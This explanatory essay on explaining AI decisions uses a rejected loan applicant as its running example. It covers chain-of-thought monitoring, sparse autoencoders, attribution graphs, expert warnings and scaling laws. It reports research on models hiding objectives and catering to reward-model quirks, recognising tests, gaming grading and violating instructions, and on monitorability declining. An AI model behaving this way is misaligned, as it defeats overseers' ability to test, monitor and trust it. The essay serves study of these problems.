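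Assessments have become more pessimistic during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' limited control over the content of their reasoning text as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase that control. Better basic training and some design changes also let models do more without written reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. OpenAI had already reported such a decline for Astra in a system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

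AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of the helpful properties are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

The argument from hard problems is not very strong for a loan application. Ana's original score took a few additions and subtractions. A model that can solve a competition problem without writing anything down can surely weigh an income, a debt and a missed payment the same way. Its chain of thought about her might be faithful, but the task is not hard enough to give a reason to think so.

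### What a rejected applicant can infer

The most dependable use of such a letter is to check its stated reasons, because Ana can compare the facts in them with her own records. If the letter cites a missed payment and she has never missed one, either her file is wrong or the model misread it, and she has grounds to demand a review whether or not the payment decided the outcome.

She can infer much less from what the letter leaves out. In the cue tests, models often failed to mention something that had demonstrably changed their answer, and final answers left out far more than chains of thought did. A letter that doesn't mention the employee's note, or her sex or race, is therefore very weak evidence that they had no effect.

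Advice about what to change is somewhere in between. If the letter implies that a smaller debt would have got Ana the loan, Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that this is more likely to be right than a guess made without the letter. But some explanations mislead, and Ana can't tell from the wording whether hers does. She should ask the lender to check the change by running the model before she spends 2,000 on it.

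A lender that simply forwards the model's letter also has a legal problem. European law requires an account of the procedure and principles the lender actually applied, and American law requires the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A plausible letter might meet either standard, but the lender wouldn't know whether it did.

The lender could check the letter quite easily by removing the stated reasons from the file and running the model again, several times because its answers can vary. If the model still refuses Ana with no missed payment and a debt of 8, the letter is wrong. To find the real reason, the lender can then delete other parts of the file one at a time, which would show that the employee's note led to the refusal. This could still fail if the file held two notes and either was enough for the model to refuse her, because deleting only one wouldn't change the decision.

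## Explanations from inside a neural network

When Ana's lender deleted the employee's note and ran its language model again, the lender learned that the note had led to the refusal, but not how the model had used it. The model might have taken the employee's opinion as evidence about Ana's finances, or it might have followed the recommendation and ignored the rest of the file. To find out, someone has to look inside the network. Researchers who do this work, called mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts.

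### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Neurons, the small units in each layer, are the obvious parts to study first. A researcher can run a lot of text or images through a network, collect the examples that make one neuron respond most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example in an image model called InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

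The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For example, a model with only two neurons could represent three things that rarely appear in a loan file by giving each a pattern of activity across both neurons: (1, 0) for a bankruptcy, (−0.5, 0.87) for a fraud alert and (−0.5, −0.87) for a change of name. To check for one of them, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in the pattern, adds the two results and replaces a negative total with zero.

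If the file mentions only a bankruptcy, the check for bankruptcy gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which count as zero. If the file also mentions a fraud alert, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for bankruptcy and fraud each give only about 0.5. If all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel out and every check gives 0. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but anyone studying the first neuron alone will see it respond to all three.

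### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can read them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do this. It converts the activity x of one layer into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, called features, none of them negative. It then rebuilds the original activity as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is the pattern that belongs to one feature and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

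‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. In the two-neuron model, the activity (1, 0) could mean one unit of bankruptcy. It could also mean two units of bankruptcy plus one each of fraud alert and name change. Both readings reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler one. Whoever trains the autoencoder has to choose λ. If it is too high, the features lose information, and if it is too low, too many are active at once for anyone to follow.

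### Attribution graphs

A list of active features still doesn't show how they produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way to trace this. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each position. Their method leaves attention alone and replaces the neurons:

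1. Train a set of features to produce the same outputs as the blocks of neurons. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million.
2. Run a prompt through this replacement, adding a correction wherever its numbers differ from the real model's.
3. Work out how much each active feature contributed to each later one, which is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The result is an attribution graph.
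4. Remove the parts that hardly affect the output, and group features with similar roles by hand.
5. Suppress or boost a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, not the model itself. In one example, Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered Sacramento. Some of the effect also ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two steps.

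Researchers at five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, later collaborated on replications and extensions, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a range of tasks, including the sum 36 + 59. A person using the schoolbook method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. Haiku worked on the size of the answer and its last digit separately:

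- For the size, features for adding a number near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- For the last digit, a feature for a number ending in 9 led to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, which is the number near 92 that ends in 5. It also used a route of intermediate precision. The feature for adding 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table.

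Ameisen and colleagues tested the trace by suppressing some of the model's features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently output 98. The answer kept its rough size, but its last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model output 91. The researchers therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit route, as expected from the graph.

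When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same features as before. The model had learned to add and to explain addition through different processes, which is one way a model's stated reasons can be inaccurate.

The same table entry also appeared when the model was completing a citation, without being asked for a sum. The citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests. But labelling features is hard, and Ameisen and colleagues at first thought this one represented a sum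 ending in 5. They could correct the mistake only because they could check every possible pair of numbers, which is not possible for a feature about creditworthiness.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases and state that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. For a smaller test model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original only half the time, on passages where the original was correct but without high confidence. The corrections in step 2 close this gap for a single prompt, but nobody can interpret them. When someone asked Haiku for malware in deliberately garbled spelling and it refused, nearly everything the graph showed for the garbled words was correction, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal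 came from.

A more serious gap for loan decisions is that the method records what information attention moved but not why. The model was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it chose B. The graph showed only that a feature marking the correct option led to that answer, not how the model identified the option as correct. A model that reads Ana's whole file has to pick out which parts matter, and it probably uses attention for much of this.

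The graphs also show only active features. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. Similarly, Ana's refusal might depend on a feature that didn't activate, which an ordinary graph wouldn't include.

The links that the graph does show may also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the real model. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse after many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found one reason for such errors in a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew. The replacement model matched the toy model's behaviour but misrepresented a calculation of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty on active features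 encouraged this. Suppose a lender's model used Ana's postcode to infer her ethnicity and then used her ethnicity to refuse her. A graph with this fault might show her postcode leading straight to the refusal and omit the use of her ethnicity, which is the step that matters most in law.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field's problem to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the salmon photographs of people and, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Sparse autoencoders, some saliency maps and even causal tests can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against specific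 alternatives. Few of the traces above meet that standard, although the swap from Texas to California comes fairly close, since a false account of the mechanism would have been unlikely to predict Sacramento.

### Hidden objectives and harmful requests

An incomplete method can still be useful. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, including by catering to their supposed quirks. Four teams who did not know this then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

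Some of the three successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but all three also depended on searching the training data. The audit is therefore strong evidence for giving auditors deep access, and weaker evidence for interpretability by itself. Most outside auditors of a lender's model would have the same limited access as the fourth team.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a model with the same kind of objective. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered chocolate, because one of the reward models' biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Features for these biases were active in every conversation, whether or not they were relevant. They contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features for ordinary cooking, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to vegetables. The researchers caution that their method would quite likely miss a dangerous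 objective, so an audit that found nothing would be only slightly reassuring.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. They compared detectors built from sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives one weight to each number in the activity. The probe did better, particularly on kinds of request missing from the training examples, and the team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

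If a probe, which is a simple classifier, can find information in the network that is missing from the features, then an explanation of a decision based on those features may leave out something the model used. The probe doesn't itself explain the decision, since it can find signs of harm without showing what the model does with them.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this machinery was unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in 2019 and now thinks it was misread. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car,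 rather than mixing unrelated ones.

Language models are the more important case. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. On this account, many neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one that gradually broadened. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

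Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more careful and accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic. In another Qwen model, switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text.

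Researchers elsewhere had reached similar conclusions using other methods. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in response both to a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and to questions about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like a random mixture. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

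Ameisen and colleagues, however, found their features substantially better than neurons on every measure they used. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the channel that carries information between layers, where space is scarcer, but not in the neurons themselves. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those labs' private models, though it seems reasonable to expect some will.

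*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the reply most relevant to explaining decisions, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 for each word or word-fragment, and the largest about 286,000. This doesn't test Cammarata's claim that 90% of neurons have one main job, which could be right. But even if every neuron had a clear label, reading 286,000 labels at one per second would take more than three days for a single word or word-fragment. Durham's HART, with its 509 readable trees, had the same problem of scale.

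*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found roughly the same for sparse autoencoders.

### From a trace to a reason for the applicant

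One published trace comes close to a determination about a person. Lindsey and colleagues described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those features led to other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, a sign of its second candidate diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding (2026)*, a philosophical paper, uses the case to argue that the model reached its answer in a way that resembles understanding.

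A doctor could check that reasoning, which is what Bundy wanted from a machine's diagnosis. However, the researchers invented the patient and chose textbook symptoms with one clear candidate diagnosis. They call the result a proof of concept. A real loan file would be much longer and messier, and Ana would not be satisfied with a method that works on a quarter of cases.

Explaining decisions this way would also take a lot of expert time. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a good graph in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. At one graph per refusal, a lender that refused 10,000 people a month would need about 15,000 hours of expert time each month, or roughly 100 full-time staff. Each graph covers only one word of output, so a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it decides would take far more time to explain.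 *ADAG* (2026) tries to automate the work by grouping the parts of a graph and having a language model describe each group. Its test case was questions about state capitals, where researchers already knew what the answer should look like.

Even an accurate, easily produced trace of a network's computation would only describe the network, not give a reason for refusing a loan. Suppose the trace showed that a feature for unstable employment raised the probability of the word *refuse*. Somebody would have to decide whether the feature was labelled correctly and whether it was a principal factor, and the lender would still have to explain why unstable employment should count against an applicant.

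In Taylor's mortgage example, rerunning the model could establish that the short loan history made the difference, but not whether the model treated it as a sign of irresponsible borrowing or of little wealth. If a trace passed through a feature for wealth, an auditor would have good reason to suspect the second, less fair explanation. The auditor could then test that suspicion on many files by suppressing the feature and by comparing applicants who differ in wealth but not in loan history. This would take a few dozen traces rather than one per refusal, so for now mechanistic interpretability looks more useful to a regulator investigating a lender's model than to Ana.

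## What experts have warned about understanding and predicting advanced AI

Researchers who trace the inner workings of language models admit that they can explain only a small part of what a model does. Since 2016, expert bodies and well-known scientists have often repeated that admission alongside two others, so that three warnings tend to merge into one:

- Nobody can reliably explain why an advanced model gave a particular output.
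- Nobody can reliably foresee what the next model will be able to do.
- Nobody can guarantee that a model will behave in use as it did in tests.

Suppose Ana's lender uses a language model to decide on loans. The lender may be unable to explain why the model rejected her application. The lender also may not know whether next year's version could infer an applicant's illness from card payments. A model that didn't use applicants' religion in any test might still use it later. Solving one of these problems wouldn't necessarily solve the others, since a perfect explanation of Ana's rejection would reveal very little about next year's version. The problem with next year's version concerns what researchers call capabilities, or what a system can do, while the problem with tests mostly concerns propensities, or what a system tends to do.

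### Governments and scientific panels

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) mostly aims to speed up AI development and remove regulation, but it also calls for breakthroughs in interpretability. The plan states that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this can make a system's behaviour hard to predict (quoted in Insurance Journal, *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence*, 2025). The advocacy group ARI welcomed the plan's call for major investment in the problem.

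"Can" is the right word in the plan. People can predict a system's behaviour from its record without any explanation, as with the imaginary self-driving car that does badly in fog. Poor understanding makes prediction harder mainly in situations that the record doesn't cover.

The most detailed official statements come from two international projects. Governments commissioned the first, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It has published an interim edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024); a full report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025); and a second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The other project is a panel of 40 scientists and experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Its first findings are in *Preliminary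 Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

| Source | Explaining outputs | Foreseeing capabilities | Conduct outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | Techniques are "severely limited" | No consensus on how to predict progress | Tests are spot checks without quantitative guarantees |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Still severely limited, but with some progress | Progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid | All methods of assessing risk have limitations |
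| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Inner workings "remain poorly understood" | New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably | Test results don't reliably predict usefulness or risk |
| United Nations, July 2026 | Many systems that make decisions about people lack explainability | Capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them | "No scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions |

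The warning about explaining AI has hardly changed since 2016. The interim edition gave much the same reason as the White House did that year, namely that training produces more parameters than anyone can follow.

The warning about behaviour has changed much more. In 2024, experts were concerned that tests covered too few situations, and that a system might behave differently with other users or after adjustments. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and to exploit loopholes in tests. They concluded that it had become harder to test models reliably before release. Developers can address the earlier problem by testing in more situations, but this helps much less if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

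The 2025 edition's account of capabilities was partly out of date before it was published. Writing finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI shared results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note saying that it had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had thought out of reach until recently. The 2026 edition added forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today's. These fairly reflect the uncertainty but give little help to someone who has to plan for 2030.

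The UN panel makes the strongest statement about conduct, and adds that there is growing evidence of agents already violating instructions. The lack of a guarantee that AI systems will follow instructions is a weak claim by itself, because nobody can guarantee that a loan officer will follow them either. The important questions are how often a system departs from its instructions and how much harm it does. The panel also points out that companies largely design their own safety evaluations.

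Only the UN panel returns to the demand for explanation recorded in 2016. It argues that opaque decisions make it harder for the people affected to get access to justice and effective remedies. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* had narrowed its scope to risks from the most capable systems, leaving subjects such as bias and privacy to others.

These documents agree partly because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Edward Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the 2016 White House report, advised on the interim edition. But the contributors also include Arvind Narayanan and other sceptics of the more alarming predictions, and the editions say that contributors disagree on some points.

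### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model makes the choices it does, even when it is only summarising a financial document. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei thought extremely capable systems might arrive at about the same time, and considered it unacceptable for people to know so little about how they worked.

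Reaching this target would address the warning about conduct more than the one about explanation. If a tool detected that a model was deceptive, a lender could decide not to use it, but the tool wouldn't explain why Ana was refused. Amodei did mention cases like hers, noting that models nobody can explain can't legally be used for mortgage decisions that require an explanation.

As of the end of 2026, the target looks ambitious. The best-known tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its developers tried, and the auditors who found a model's hidden objective also relied on its training data. Anthropic would profit if lenders could use its models for mortgages, so Amodei has a financial interest in the research. But a company that only wanted to sell models probably wouldn't advertise that it doesn't understand them.

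### What AI researchers expect of explanations

Policymakers have sometimes expected more than researchers can deliver. When the US senator Chuck Schumer proposed AI rules that included explainability, the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju told TIME that there were "gaps between what the policymakers think we can do and the technical realities".

A large survey suggests that many AI researchers doubt users will soon be able to find out why an AI system made a particular choice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 912 were asked how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a particular choice. This meant that the AI would give a correct and understandable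 account of how it had reached the choice internally, whether or not the choice was right. The median answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of 10–40%. Only 20% thought it more likely than not.

This is a demanding standard. The lender discovered that the employee's note had led to Ana being refused, but that wouldn't count as knowing the true reasons, because the AI had not explained its internal process. So the result doesn't mean that most researchers consider useful explanations impossible.

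The survey also asked respondents, about 650 of whom answered, how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The median answer was an even chance. Respondents may have expected 15 more years of research to help, but the condition was also easier to meet, since the question was about "at least some" systems rather than typical ones. In the same set of questions, 69.1% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would frequently surprise people.

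About 15% of the people invited took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes checks on whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. The wording of the questions is probably a bigger problem. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Since the two questions describe nearly the same event, the 69-year gap suggests that the 20% figure might also have been quite different with another definition of "true reasons".

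### Christiano and Hinton on control

The most alarming recent statements are about what AI systems might do, whether or not anyone can explain them. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

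If that is right, a good test score is weak evidence of good conduct, because the model may have learned to get good scores rather than to behave well. Researchers can test whether models do this, but the three-year estimate is a personal judgement and much harder to check.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that people do not know how to keep it under control. But in a 2018 interview with Wired, he said it would be a "complete disaster" if regulators insisted that companies explain how their AI systems work. In 2020, he asked whether a cancer patient should be forbidden to choose an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain itself over a human surgeon who cures 80%.

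These positions are compatible. The surgeon in the example has a known cure rate, which the patient can rely on without understanding the system. Hinton's later fear is about systems with no such figure.

### Can tested reliability replace explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London defended a view like Hinton's in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that they still don't fully understand lithium's effect on mood, but that they had good evidence both drugs helped. Medical theories have often been convincing and wrong. London concluded that regulators should require careful testing for a particular use, and that insisting on explanations could lead hospitals to choose less accurate systems.

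This is a good reply to Bundy, who argued that doctors can't responsibly accept a diagnosis without some account of the reasoning. Doctors already accept some treatments without knowing how they work. But it is hard to know when the testing is good enough. More testing on past records wouldn't have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia models, because the records themselves contained the misleading pattern. A trial in which the model decided who went home might have exposed it, but only by harming patients. Reading a model was a much safer way to find this error.

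In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that interpretability is poorly defined and usually matters only as a means to other goals, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, that people can often achieve in other ways. This argument fits Ana's case fairly well, since a copy of her file could reveal a clerk's mistake and a rerun could reveal discrimination, though neither would tell her why the lender thinks its rule is justified.

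*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), an article by the law firm Debevoise, responds to the warning about explanation with a version of the double-standard objection. It argues that for most decisions by generative AI, companies can already provide as much explanation as they would expect from a person. It distinguishes explaining the model from explaining the data or the process around it. A lender could document what information it gave the model and who reviewed the result, but those records wouldn't show that the model had relied on the employee's note. A loan officer might not have admitted to relying on it either.

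The case for reliability is strongest for a system with one fixed job. The United Nations panel makes a similar point when it notes that AI built for a specific diagnostic task fits within existing medical regulation, whereas general-purpose AI is harder to govern. A credit score also has one job, and the lender eventually finds out which borrowers repaid. (It doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even this record is incomplete.)

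For general-purpose systems, the warning about conduct weakens London's argument for relying on testing instead of explanation. As the interim Bengio report noted, the uses of these systems are often not defined in advance, so there is no single task for which to measure reliability. And if a model can recognise a test, which a drug can't do, its test results may not show how it will behave with patients or borrowers. Anyone who makes London's argument about these systems therefore has to show that test results still predict behaviour in use.

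### Slow institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dissent in a different way in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those improvements. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They regard society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from failures, as the most neglected defence.

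Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Kapoor and Bommasani as members of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Their argument doesn't refute any of the three warnings. But if institutions adopt AI slowly and can recover from its mistakes, it matters less that nobody can foresee every mistake. In lending, resilience might mean appeals, staff who can overturn a refusal, and limits on how many decisions a new model makes before someone checks them.

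The UN panel gives evidence for both fast and slow adoption of AI, and resilience would be useful in either case. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but the panel also notes that factories had electricity for decades before it clearly made them more productive, because owners first had to redesign the factories. Trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around it. Slow adoption seems less likely in lending, though, because lenders already automate many decisions and could replace one model with another without reorganising much.

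### The forecast in the 2016 cover letter

The cover letter to the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broadly applicable intelligence in the next 20 years. According to the report itself, the consensus among private-sector experts was that this would take "at least decades". A footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

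The 20 years run until October 2036, so the forecast could still turn out right, but it now looks overconfident. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, so their chance for 2036 would lie somewhere in between. The letter's milestone is less demanding, so they would presumably have given it a higher chance.

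Those forecasts have also changed quickly. The date for a 50% chance shifted by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the next survey. Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had expected, according to the United Nations panel.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a more recent survey, in which the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed, though its score on future sets may be lower. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months, experts had raised their expectations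 of AI's impact.

Experts have also sometimes overestimated how quickly AI would progress. According to the 2016 report, Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The Council may have been cautious partly because of that history. One-year forecasts can also be fairly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue.

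This record supports the warning that nobody can reliably foresee new capabilities. It is also a reason to treat any confident timeline with caution, whether the Council's 20 years or Christiano's three. It has much less bearing on the warnings about explanation and conduct, which mainly describe what researchers can't do today. Experts can be right about that even if they are poor at predicting what AI will do next.

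## How well the behaviour of advanced AI has been predicted

Developers can forecast a large language model's loss quite accurately before they train it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. To calculate it, the developer takes text that the model hasn't seen, looks up the probability the model gave to each word that came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, while a probability of 1/2 would bring the loss down to 0.69.

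### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase a model's size, its training data or the computing power they use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing power, though the same form works for model size and data. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from smaller models. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers interpret this floor as the unpredictability of language, since most sentences can continue in more than one way.

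The exponent α is usually small. If it is 0.05, using ten times as much computing power multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of only 11%. Halving that part would take about a million times as much computing power. Progress is therefore expensive, but developers can measure the curve on cheap models and extend it. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, according to its technical report (2023). *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude for both language and images, although researchers are still working out why.

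Ana's lender wants to know whether next year's model can read a bank statement correctly, but the formula predicts only loss. OpenAI also forecast how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, with some success, but acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### A 30-step answer

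Suppose the lender asks a model to work out Ana's average monthly spending from her bank statements. This takes 30 steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the answer right with probability p³⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
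| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Accuracy per step rises steadily, but the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Someone who marked only complete answers might miss the early progress. At an accuracy of 0.80 per step, the model would have an 88% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

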